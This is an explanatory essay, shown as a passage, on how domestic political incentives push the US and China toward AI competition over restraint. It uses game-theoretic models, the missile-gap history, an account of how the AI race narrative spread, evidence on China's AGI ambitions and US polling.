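# Domestic political incentives that push governments toward AI competition over restraint

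## What competition and restraint mean, and how domestic politics enters the choice

Domestic political incentives are the gains and losses at home that politicians and officials face when they choose a policy. They affect how every government with a serious AI industry chooses between pushing for a national lead in the technology and accepting limits on it. Most game models treat each state as a single player, usually the United States or China, responding to what it expects the other to do. But governments are made up of people with elections to win and budgets to protect, and some of them gain or lose from AI policy whatever the rival does.

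Competition means policy intended to gain or keep a national lead in AI. A government can compete by speeding up AI development at home, for example by subsidising data centres, or by slowing a rival through measures such as export controls (legal limits on selling technology such as advanced chips abroad). Restraint means accepting limits, alone or by agreement with other states, on the pace of AI development or on how companies and governments build and use AI. A government can compete and accept restraint at the same time, for example by requiring its own companies to run safety tests while denying chips to a rival.

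"Racing" is a narrower term than "competition", and many competitive policies don't count as racing. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) applies the term to a state that acts on advanced AI primarily to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) before anyone else. The paper defines AGI as AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. A racing state avoids rules that might slow its own developers and tries to slow everyone else's.

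A domestic incentive is a gain or loss in votes, money, jobs, budget or career that a decision-maker would face even if the choice left national security unchanged. A president who backs a chip factory because the army needs chips has a security reason. If the factory also brings jobs to a closely fought state, the president has a domestic reason too, and would still have it if the army turned out not to need the chips. Having a domestic incentive does not imply bad faith, since a legislator can sincerely want to beat China and also benefit politically from saying so.

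### Who decides

In the United States, the president directs the executive branch and negotiates with foreign governments, while Congress writes the statutes and appropriates the money. Agencies turn the president's directions and the statutes into working rules. The Commerce Department, for instance, administers most export controls on chips. The armed forces decide which military systems to request. Firms and voters put pressure on the people who make these decisions but don't make them directly.

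Calls for competition come from several of these places. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) collects three of them. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. President Trump has proclaimed that whoever wins AI wins. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in August 2026 of the importance of accelerating American innovation and slowing rivals. Quotations cannot establish the speakers' motives, but the three would lose quite different things if the United States slowed down. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that since 2022, especially in the United States, both politicians and executives have increasingly invoked an arms race to resist regulation at home and limits agreed abroad.

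In the tabletop game Intelligence Rising, people play the American and Chinese governments and the leading AI firms. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports the impressions of the game's three lead facilitators from 43 games. In these games, firms generally stressed safety to governments but often gave it a lower priority internally. Government policy tended to arrive late, and US elections disrupted long-term strategy. Cooperation was usually possible only when a government imposed it by nationalising firms or entering partnerships with them. Because these are recollections of role-play, they are more useful for forming hypotheses about governments than as evidence of how governments behave.

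### The security dilemma

States may compete for reasons unrelated to domestic politics. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978) gives the classic account. A state that wants only to be safe takes steps to protect itself, and many of those steps make other states less safe. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size threatened any country with a coast or colonies. Other states arm in response, and all of them end up worse off even though none wanted a fight.

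Jervis uses Rousseau's stag hunt to illustrate the problem. If all the hunters help trap the stag, they all eat well. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, the stag escapes and the rest get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, but one who doesn't trust the others to stay will chase a rabbit instead, and voicing that distrust makes the others more likely to leave too.

Rendall and colleagues expect advanced AI to make this dilemma intense. If leaders believe that the first country to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) could dominate the rest, they will see misplaced trust as extremely dangerous. AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, which makes it difficult to reassure a rival. Analysts dispute whether China is racing toward superintelligence, but the fear that it might be is enough to create the dilemma.

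Governments can face a security dilemma without any pressure from voters, donors or defence contractors. Constituents would also want subsidies even if their government had no rival. In practice, the security dilemma and domestic politics interact, and domestic politics can push a government toward either competition or restraint. Jervis observed that cooperation becomes especially hard when a military-industrial complex presses for arms for their own sake. He also observed that when pressing needs at home mean a country must give up more to arm itself, the state behaves as though it were less vulnerable.

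Jervis also quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about building a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author considered what would happen if Britain built alone, if Russia built alone and if both built, and concluded in favour of building. The author never mentioned the possibility that neither would build, and that omission more or less settled the answer in advance.

### A two-state example

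Two states, A and B, each choose either to restrain or to compete. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for the nation as a whole. They are illustrative and not based on data.

| | B restrains | B competes |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 1, B gets 3 |
| **A competes** | A gets 3, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Mutual restraint is stable because a state that breaks away from it lowers its own payoff from 4 to 3. Mutual competition is also stable, because a state that stops competing on its own drops from 2 to 1. This is again a stag hunt, in which both states prefer to restrain together but neither wants to restrain alone.

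Now suppose leaders care about both the national payoff and a domestic reward, *d*, which they get only if they compete. This reward is the votes, donations or career prospects that competing brings, minus those that restraint would have brought. It can be negative if voters punish a leader for competing. If the rival shows restraint, the leader gets 4 from restraint or 3 + *d* from competing. If the rival competes, those payoffs are 1 and 2 + *d*.

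If *d* is above 1, the leader will compete whatever the rival does. One such leader is enough to make both states compete. If *d* is 2 in state A and zero in state B, A competes. B's leader has nothing to gain at home, but now gets 1 by restraining and 2 by competing, and so competes as well. Both nations get 2 instead of the 4 they could have had, entirely because of A's politics. People in A, watching B compete, may well take it as proof that they were right about B.

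If *d* is below −1, restraint is better in both cases, even against a rival that competes.

When *d* is between −1 and 1, the leader's choice depends on expectations. Let *q* be the leader's estimate of the chance that the rival will restrain. Restraining is worth 4*q* + (1 − *q*) on average, and competing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*) + *d*. Restraint is better when *q* is greater than (1 + *d*)/2. With no domestic reward, a leader needs to be more than 50% confident that the rival will restrain. A reward of 0.5 is too small to decide the choice by itself, but it raises that threshold to 75%. If the rival's leader can see that A now needs 75% confidence, the rival's leader has less reason to trust A to restrain.

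Changes in security also shift this threshold. If restraining alone did less harm, so that the outcome rated 1.5 instead of 1, a leader with no domestic reward would need only a one-in-three chance of the rival restraining to choose restraint too. Jervis made the general point that a state can risk trusting a rival if it can withstand being cheated.

What voters want from a leader often depends on what the rival is doing, so treating the political reward as fixed is a simplification. *Domestic Political Survival and International Conflict* (Baliga, Lucca and Sjöström, 2011) models two leaders who each act aggressively or peacefully and for whom staying in office is worth *R*. In a full democracy, the median voter wants the leader to match the other side, so a leader loses office by being peaceful toward an aggressor or by attacking a peaceful neighbour. If *p* is the probability that the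 rival is aggressive, concern for office adds *pR* − (1 − *p*)*R* to the case for aggression. This is positive when *p* is above one half and negative when it is below, so the same electorate can make a leader more hawkish or more dovish depending on how threatening the rival looks.

In what Baliga and colleagues call a limited democracy, hawks can bring a leader down but doves cannot. The added term is then *pR*, which is never negative. A dictator in their model stays in office regardless, so has no such term. Turning either country into a limited democracy makes both leaders more likely to choose aggression, much as a high *d* in one state does in the simpler game.

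They checked the model against records of militarised disputes from 1816 to 2000. Pairs of limited democracies were the most prone to conflict, and they estimated that a dispute would be roughly 35% less likely if both countries became dictatorships. The pattern is strong before the Second World War but harder to establish afterwards, when few countries were limited democracies. Threats and shows of force are very different from AI policy, so although the mechanism may carry over, there is no reason to expect an effect of the same size.

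### Which payoffs make racing the better choice

The example assumes that mutual restraint is the best outcome for each nation, which many people deny. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual objection to a moratorium on superintelligence. According to this objection, the United States would fall behind if it stopped and China continued, so each state does better by racing whatever the other does. On that view, a leader who competes is serving the country, even if competing also brings domestic political rewards.

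The objection holds only if competing alone is better than mutual restraint and competing together is better than restraining alone. If both sides also prefer mutual restraint to mutual competition, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with a payoff matrix of this kind to represent the view they oppose, then revise it. They first lower the value of mutual racing from 2 to 1, arguing that a race raises the risk of catastrophe. They then lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because the leader may never get far enough ahead to dominate. With these values, racing is the better choice only if the opponent races, and they are unsure that it is better even then. Finally, they raise the value of mutual restraint to 5 to account for the benefits of cooperation, which makes the game a stag hunt.

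The last column of the table below applies the domestic reward from the worked example to three of their matrices.

| Payoffs to one state | Both restrain | Competes alone | Both compete | Restrains alone | Competing is always better if *d* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| After doubts about risk and dominance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After adding gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
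| Worked example | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend their numbers only as rankings, so the difference between a threshold of 1 and one of 2 means little. Domestic politics matters most when competing alone and mutual restraint are about equally good for the nation. At a threshold of zero they are exactly equal, so any domestic reward, however small, is enough to make the leader compete.

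*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) derives a prisoner's dilemma from a formula in which each state's security equals its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. If safety work slows capability, a state that pauses for safety while its rival continues must lose, so both sides cut safety to the minimum. But the formula has no term for an accident that harms everyone, so its assumptions guarantee that racing wins.

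Roussel and colleagues model a race that carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and they vary how bad the catastrophe is compared with the benefit of winning safely. Both states race when they are nearly level and see the relative harm as low, and both pause when they see it as high enough. Between these cases, either mutual restraint requires trust, or the front-runner pauses while the laggard races to catch up. These choices depend on how much harm leaders believe a catastrophe would do. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, goes further and argues that the case for racing undermines itself, because a race makes sense only if superintelligence would overpower other militaries, and a system that powerful would also give rivals reason to attack before its completion and would be disastrous to lose control of.

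In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that continually choose how fast to advance while safety research improves at a steady rate. Whenever the leading firm's capability runs ahead of safety, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Fudenberg and Koh mainly study equilibria in which each firm responds only to the current state of play. If the risk is low, racing is the only such equilibrium. If it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium but pacing is, with the leader waiting for safety or its rival to catch up. At intermediate risk, either can happen, which is the same three-way division that *d* produces. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

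Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain when the players discount the future more heavily, and when a firm can hide its progress for longer, since it can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. A politician who faces voters in two years and expects any disaster to come later than that is discounting in much the same way, although Fudenberg and Koh do not model elections. Similarly, in a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues, which *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) lists among the precursors of its own, the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe.

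The prisoner's dilemma may still be the right description if the chance of catastrophe is small and the winner's advantage is large, and nobody can observe the true payoffs directly. Domestic politics would still matter in that case. Both nations would prefer mutual restraint to mutual competition, so an agreement that each could verify and enforce would leave both better off, but someone would have to propose it and get it approved at home.

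### The argument and two tests

The claim that domestic politics drives AI competition has four premises:

1. Decision-makers gain votes, money, jobs for constituents, budgets or career prospects by taking competitive positions.
2. They lose some of the same things by proposing restraint.
3. These gains and losses move policy toward more competition than the rival's conduct would justify.
4. The country ends up worse off than it could have been.

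Each can fail on its own. A senator might win applause for tough talk about China yet suffer no political harm from supporting a safety treaty. Politicians might gain from competitive speeches that never change a budget or a law. Policy might go beyond what security requires and still leave the country better off, because subsidized factories and research have value of their own.

Judging whether a policy goes further than a rival's conduct justifies requires a standard. *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?* (Glaser, 2004) offers one for weapons. A state should build up its arms, even at the risk of war, if doing so is the best way to protect itself in the environment it faces. A build-up poorly suited to that environment makes the state less secure. This standard is clear in principle but hard to apply to AI, where experts disagree about both the dangers and the potential gains.

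Jackson and Morelli formally model the link between a leader's gains and a country's losses in *Political Bias and War*. They define a leader as politically biased when the leader's ratio of risk to reward from a war differs from the country's. If neither leader is biased and the two countries can enforce a deal, there is always some payment from one to the other that would prevent war. If one leader is biased enough, there may be no such payment. The same could be true of an AI agreement that would benefit both populations but not the leaders who had to sign it.

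Since the payoffs can't be observed, the evidence has to come from behaviour. One of two available tests is whether policy changes when domestic conditions change and the rival does not. In the two-state game, this means changing *d* while holding the national payoffs fixed. Elections are an obvious but imperfect test, because a new president may hold different beliefs about China as well as owe favours to different people. A cleaner case would be a legislator who votes differently on defence after redistricting adds a defence plant to the district, since redistricting provides no new information about a foreign rival.

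The other test is to look at what governments do when security advice and domestic interests conflict. Most of the time they agree, and a competitive policy fits either explanation. They conflict when, for example, generals want to retire a weapon built in an important district, or officials want to deny a rival the chips that a domestic company wants to sell. In the chip case the domestic interest favours less competition, so the test can be used whichever policy domestic politics favours. The test is weaker because security agencies also have budgets and careers to protect, and their advice may already reflect those interests.

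## Describing a rival as a threat

Leaders judge how far to trust a rival partly from what officials, companies and journalists tell them, and some of these sources benefit when others are afraid. Threat inflation means overstating a danger relative to the evidence the speaker has at the time. Whether a warning later proves right does not determine whether it was inflated.

Suppose analysts see a 10% chance that a rival has a secret weapons programme. A minister who reports that figure and asks for money to prepare is giving an accurate warning whether or not the programme exists, but announcing that the rival has the programme would inflate the threat, even if the claim turned out to be true.

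Securitisation means presenting an issue as a matter of survival so that exceptional measures become acceptable, whether or not the danger is real. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and their colleagues developed the concept in the 1990s to explain how an issue moves out of ordinary politics, where people can bargain over trade-offs. Securitisation works only if an audience accepts the claim. It is different from exaggeration. A government can securitise a real danger, for example by declaring an emergency during a deadly epidemic, and a steelmaker can exaggerate foreign competition to win a small tariff without securitising it.

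Lambach, Landwehr-Matlé and Oppermann regard the widespread perception of a "Tech War" between the United States, China and the European Union as an example of securitisation. Chinese leaders both object to the practice and engage in it. According to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026), Xi Jinping opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI in a July 2026 speech, a veiled criticism of American chip controls. Two months later, his state security minister wrote that AI posed threats to Communist Party rule.

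### Why exaggeration can survive open debate

In a democracy, exaggerated claims about a foreign threat can survive challenges from opponents and reporters because the people who know most about the threat usually work for the armed forces, the intelligence agencies or the companies that supply them. Voters can't inspect a missile site, and officials who hold contrary evidence may have to keep it secret. Similarly, some of the best-informed judges of Chinese AI models work for the American firms that compete with them. Rendall and colleagues compare the AI industry's lobbying to past cases in which groups with privileged information and a narrow interest in competitive policies exaggerated foreign threats.

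Officials also face uneven penalties for being wrong. Let *p* be an official's estimate of the chance that a threat is real, *a* the damage to the official's career from warning of a threat that doesn't exist, and *b* the damage from staying silent about one that does. Warning is the safer choice when *pb* is greater than (1 − *p*)*a*, or when *p* is above *a*/(*a* + *b*). If missing a threat does nine times as much damage as raising a false alarm, the official will warn whenever *p* is above 10%. Listeners may take the warning to mean that the threat is likely.

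This caution may serve the country well. If a false alarm only wastes some money and a missed threat loses a war, a 10% threshold for warning could even be too high. But a false alarm can also start an arms race. If the two mistakes would harm the nation equally, the threshold should be 50%, and an official who warns at 20% or 30% is putting a career ahead of the country's interests. Politicians can also be punished for false alarms. After American forces failed to find stockpiles of banned weapons in Iraq in 2003, politicians who had said the stockpiles existed faced criticism for years.

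A warning about a rival tends to attract support from whoever sells the proposed response. A missile manufacturer has good reason to pay for research, advertisements and lobbyists if a large contract depends on public alarm. Each taxpayer would save only a little if the alarm were proved false, so few people have a comparable reason to pay for a rebuttal.

### The missile gap

The best-known American example began in 1957, when the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile in August and launched the Sputnik satellite in October. In November, a committee appointed by President Eisenhower warned him that American bombers could soon be vulnerable to a Soviet missile attack. Its conclusions leaked to the press. In 1958 the columnist Joseph Alsop predicted that by 1961 the Soviet Union would have 1,000 intercontinental missiles and the United States 70.

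Several groups stood to gain from talk of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. Democrats could accuse President Eisenhower, a Republican and former general, of neglecting defence, and John F. Kennedy did so in his successful 1960 campaign. Senator Stuart Symington, a former Air Force secretary who also sought the Democratic nomination, got some of his figures from a former aide who had become an executive at Convair, the maker of the Atlas missile. Within the intelligence community, the Air Force gave the highest estimates of future Soviet missile numbers, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest.

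Eisenhower doubted the missile gap, partly because U-2 spy planes had found no sign of large missile deployments. He would not reveal the secret flights to defend himself, and the planes had photographed too little of the Soviet Union to settle the matter. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged belief in the gap by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. An American in 1958 could therefore have sincerely believed in the gap, even after considering the evidence carefully.

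American reconnaissance satellites began returning film in August 1960. In February 1961 Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, told reporters that there was no missile gap in the Soviet Union's favour. The United States was ahead, and by September its intelligence agencies had cut their estimate of Soviet missile launchers to between 10 and 25. Later evidence suggested that the true number was even lower.

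Kennedy had already sped up the Polaris and Minuteman missile programmes, and the build-up continued after the gap disappeared, with the Minuteman force eventually reaching 1,000 missiles. The new missiles had other justifications, such as being harder to destroy in a surprise attack, and the Berlin crisis of 1961 gave Kennedy more reason to arm. Even so, the discovery that the Soviet Union had fewer missiles than feared did little to shrink a programme that already had money, manufacturers and political backing. The Soviet Union built up its own force through the 1960s and overtook the United States in intercontinental missiles around the end of the decade.

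### How the AI race narrative spread

The race narrative is the claim that the United States and China are competing to reach decisive AI first, and that losing would be a disaster. *When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces the history of this claim through advertisements, testimony, industry papers and government appointments, and examines it alongside the policies and contracts its promoters wanted. One of the four also described the research in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

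In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Soon afterwards, an article in *The Atlantic*, sponsored by the defence contractor Booz Allen, described a technological contest at least as consequential as the space race. The same year Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and sought billions of dollars in public money for OpenAI to match it. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, facing senators after a scandal over Facebook users' data, warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese firms get ahead.

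The National Security Commission on AI made the argument official in 2021. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it, and many of its members came from the technology industry. The commission warned that the United States was underprepared and that China's progress should concern all Americans. It recommended more federal research funding, a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed broad controls on advanced chips. Paul Triolo argues in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that American concern had shifted over the previous two years from the misuse of AI in general to China in particular.

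In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), invoking the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. It offered little evidence that China had a comparable programme.

When the Trump administration asked for advice on its 2025 AI Action Plan, the leading companies all framed their answers around international competition. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes OpenAI's warning of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Anthropic cited China's efforts to build powerful systems with both military and civilian uses, and Google described a global competition whose outcome policy decisions would determine. According to Transformer, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal, including those on data centres, government use of AI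 and looser copyright rules for training data. The finished plan opens by declaring a race for global dominance, but it mentions China only twice, by Dodge and Hochberg's (2026) count in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. They think the government worries too little about China.

The premise that America must win an AI race with China has been used to support opposite policies. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants tighter chip controls so that China cannot build powerful AI first. Nvidia, which makes the chips, calls the controls misguided and says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, defined winning as having the world run on American technology rather than Chinese. Under that definition, the race is for market share, and losing it would be a commercial setback.

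Coming second in AI is a disaster only if the race is for decisive power. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the argument that it is such a race the dominance doctrine. Under this doctrine, AI systems take over AI research, so a small lead keeps growing. The leader uses that lead to build weapons that can neutralise every opponent's defences, including nuclear ones, and its operators keep control of the system throughout. If any of these steps fails, coming second may be survivable and coming first may bring no lasting advantage. Several Trump advisers have rejected the idea that AGI is close, yet the administration still describes AI as a race.

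### Evidence that domestic interests drove it

*Chips* shows that many promoters of the threat narrative stood to gain from it, and often did. Palantir and Scale AI urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China, and both won large defence contracts. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a 2024 essay that the free world's survival depended on beating China, then started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. Companies have also used the argument to oppose particular bills. In *AI Arms Race 2.0*, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, calls the arms race framing "a critical asset for US AI firms" because it brings them government patronage.

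This is good evidence of who used the argument and for what, but weaker evidence that the argument caused the policies, since the Pentagon might have bought the same software without it. Some of the people involved also had concerns that had little to do with selling anything. Jason Matheny, one of the officials whose work led to the 2022 chip controls, had researched threats to humanity's survival at Oxford before he worked at the National Security Commission on AI. The controls reduced American chip companies' sales. Aschenbrenner's fund is consistent with either sincere belief or a commercial motive, because people who sincerely expect a race also have reason to bet on one.

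Senate hearings are one way industry arguments reach legislators. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI oversight that a Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach classified the witnesses by affiliation, then grouped short passages of testimony into themes. Industry witnesses repeatedly presented AI as enormously beneficial and inevitable, and senators took up both ideas. Leach calls the remaining theme AI nationalism, the belief that American companies build technology that promotes the country's values and interests.

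A scientist from Nvidia told senators that they had to weigh security concerns against preserving the American lead. Senator Chris Coons worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the values of the Communist Party and wanted AI that would strengthen open societies. Leach also noticed that claims lost their qualifications as they passed from witnesses to senators. Altman said that AI might one day help cure cancer but that current systems couldn't, and Senator Richard Blumenthal later listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". A warning about China could lose its qualifications in the same way, though Leach's example concerns benefits.

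Leach describes the participants as overwhelmingly from the technology industry and counts ten of sixteen as industry representatives. But the study lists 21 witnesses and classes eight as purely industry and three as partly industry. The witnesses also included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, computer scientists who had publicly called for a pause in training the most powerful systems. Leach chose representative quotations and did not measure how often each theme appeared. The study shows that senators and companies shared a vocabulary, but Coons could have come to distrust the Communist Party without Nvidia's influence.

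### The case for taking the warnings seriously

Chinese developers are close behind American ones. Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world for overall capability in July 2026, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). By September it had fallen to ninth as American companies released new models. That month, the FBI and two other US agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models on a large scale. If the accusation is right, some of China's progress depends on copying American models, which helps a follower catch up more than it helps it take the lead.

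Governments already use AI against their adversaries. Dodge and Hochberg cite Anthropic's November 2025 disclosure that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool to carry out 80% to 90% of an espionage campaign. The group attacked about 30 targets and broke into roughly four. Because the attackers used an American product, the case for tighter security at American companies is at least as strong as the case for building models faster. The fear is also mutual. The Chinese commentator Zhou Li (2026) cites foreign reports that US forces used generative AI to choose targets in operations against Iran in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, an essay on AI and world order.

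Dodge and Hochberg see the underlying problem as the American and Chinese governments wanting incompatible world orders. They expect China to sign limits on AI and cheat, while American courts hold American companies to the rules. They also argue that a country behind in advanced models and chips gains from any agreement that slows the leader. They recommend that the United States move as quickly as possible and deny China access to the technology. Someone with no financial interest in AI companies could accept all of this.

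A claim can be true even if the speaker gains from making it. The speaker's motives matter most when outsiders can't check the claim, as with a firm's account of what a rival is secretly planning, and much less when they can, as with claims about a model that anyone can download and test. Critics of the race narrative have interests too. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, finances work on AI risk and, under its former name, Open Philanthropy, paid for some of the policy research behind the Biden administration's approach. Chinese officials benefit if Americans believe that China isn't racing.

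### Is China racing toward AGI?

A strong Chinese AI model shows what a company can build, but it doesn't show that the government is trying to reach AGI before the United States, much less that it expects AGI to bring world dominance. Ó hÉigeartaigh has written that the claim that China is racing toward superintelligence comes almost entirely from people connected with the United States.

The evidence for this view is mainly what the Chinese government publishes and pays for. Its AI+ Initiative, a national plan for spreading AI through the economy, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. Chinese economic planners compare AI to the steam engine and electricity. Transformer also reports that the government has not made a concerted effort to pool the country's computing power,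 which a state-led AGI effort would need. Writing in The Wire China in 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argued that most influential policy advisers in China did not think AGI was imminent, and that the real AGI race was between American companies.

Observers outside that group describe similar priorities. VandeHei (2026) writes in *Inside China's mind on AI* that Chinese officials concentrate on getting AI into every level of the economy in forms they can monitor and steer. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as racing in other directions because of the government's priorities and the constraints on their industry. Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher, lists these directions as efficiency, adoption and AI in physical machines.

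Race language also appears in China, and evidence of it grew during 2026. Mint reports that the state security minister's September article called AI the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States, and that Beijing defended its pace while Americans debated slowing down. Xi has said that AI will determine whether China can compete globally. Zhou's essay describes the world's major countries as competing fiercely for the commanding heights of future development.

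Chinese companies have also become more openly ambitious. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, a very plain idea. His impression is that Chinese firms increasingly believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. That difference matters because the dominance doctrine depends on AI far beyond human ability. In November, an article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival, but it did not call for slowing down. A government that believed the warning would have reason both to seek limits and to fear a rival getting there first.

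Much of the evidence that China is not racing to build AGI could reflect what it is able to do more than what it wants. Kwan Yee Ng, of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, says that betting everything on computing power would make little sense for laboratories with fewer advanced chips and less capital. If chips became plentiful, the same government might choose differently. As of late 2026, there is public evidence of intense Chinese competition in AI and of serious interest in AGI among companies, but not of a state-led sprint to AGI like the one the American commission wanted in 2024. A secret programme remains possible, but nobody has produced good evidence of one.

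Qian points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that American commentators have kept describing China as catching up in AI or even winning, although evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models months behind American ones. Some commentators shift from general AI capability to other areas where China looks strong. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and Chinese AI developers are shorter of advanced chips than of power. Some leading researchers have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Qian thinks Americans often mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements, much as some Americans once believed Khrushchev's claims.

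Qian also asked people in Washington how large a lead would make them comfortable with slowing down, and none had a clear answer. Amodei has proposed slowing AI development, but only by as much as the American lead allows, and he wants that lead to be as large as possible. A politician who adopts this standard without naming a figure can always say the lead is still too small.

### Can the narrative make itself true?

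An exaggerated account of a race could help start a real one. In the two-state example, a leader with no domestic reward for competing chooses restraint only when more than 50% confident that the rival will do the same. Suppose China's leaders see a 60% chance of American restraint, then lower their estimate to 40% after hearing American officials declare a race for global dominance. They now choose to compete, which seems to confirm the American warnings.

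Rendall and colleagues think China may feel compelled to race if the narrative takes hold. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026) likewise warns that the framing could be self-fulfilling, whether or not it is accurate. At a 2025 conference in Shanghai, held just as the American AI Action Plan appeared, a Chinese participant said the plan's opening line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. Chip controls may have a similar effect, since they give Xi another reason to push for a self-sufficient Chinese industry.

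The timing complicates this account, because China announced its aim of leading the world in AI in 2017 and the American race narrative grew partly in response. American policy has also been less consistent than the rhetoric. Rendall and colleagues note that the government has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Chinese leaders who consider Washington's actions as well as its rhetoric might not conclude that it is racing at any cost.

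Extreme fear can also push governments toward an agreement. *AI and the Logic of Arms Racing* (2026), a University of Chicago thesis, argues that calling the competition an arms race helps to produce one. But it distinguishes races over resources such as chips and talent from races that governments consider necessary for survival, and finds that the second kind can create incentives to cooperate. In November 2026, after years of talk of a race in both countries, the US and Chinese presidents agreed on the need for some joint limits on AI. Whether a frightening description of AI leads people to race or negotiate depends partly on which they fear more, the rival or the technology.

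## What voters say they want

In the two-state example, a leader with a large enough domestic reward for competing will compete whatever the rival does. Votes are the most obvious source of that reward. Polls show that most Americans want their country to lead in AI, but a large majority also want safety rules, even if those rules somewhat reduce that lead. Few voters treat either issue as a main reason for choosing a candidate.

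People can approve of a goal without being willing to pay for it. Someone may want a shorter commute and still vote against the tax that would build the road. A preference may also have low salience, meaning that it has little effect on how someone votes. A voter who favours strict AI rules may still back a candidate who opposes them but promises cheaper groceries.

### Support for an American lead

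The best polling evidence for the race narrative is *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) from RAND, a research institute that funded the work from its own income and philanthropic gifts. In spring 2025, RAND asked 2,000 adults to rate the importance of US leadership in AI from 0 to 10; 72% gave at least a 6, and 37% gave a 10. Concern about China becoming the leader was just as high. RAND concluded that the public agrees AI is a contest the country must win, but the question did not mention anything respondents would have to give up for US leadership.

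Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a survey of 3,488 adults from 22 to 28 June 2026, in which 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead and another 34% said it was somewhat important. The combined 77% is close to the 72% RAND found a year earlier, so much of the apparent drop in support may come from which answers each pollster counted. The differences by party and age are clearer. Among Republicans, 54% chose one of the top two answers, compared with 34% of Democrats. Among people aged 65 and over, 56% did, compared with 26% of those under 30.

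Pew Research Center also found that 36% of Americans think China is ahead in AI and 12% think the United States is, although American models are ahead. Believing that China is ahead may not make people want to speed up. Democrats are more likely than Republicans to believe it (43% to 30%) but less likely to think an American lead matters.

Neither poll let people reject the idea of a race. American Compass (2026), a conservative think tank that campaigns for a ban on selling advanced AI chips to China, offered that option in a YouGov survey of 1,000 registered voters conducted from 1 to 5 May 2026. In that survey, 32% said winning the AI race was very important and 18% somewhat important, but 25% chose "AI is not a 'race,' everyone benefits from technological progress". Among Democrats, 35% chose that answer.

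### What people would give up for it

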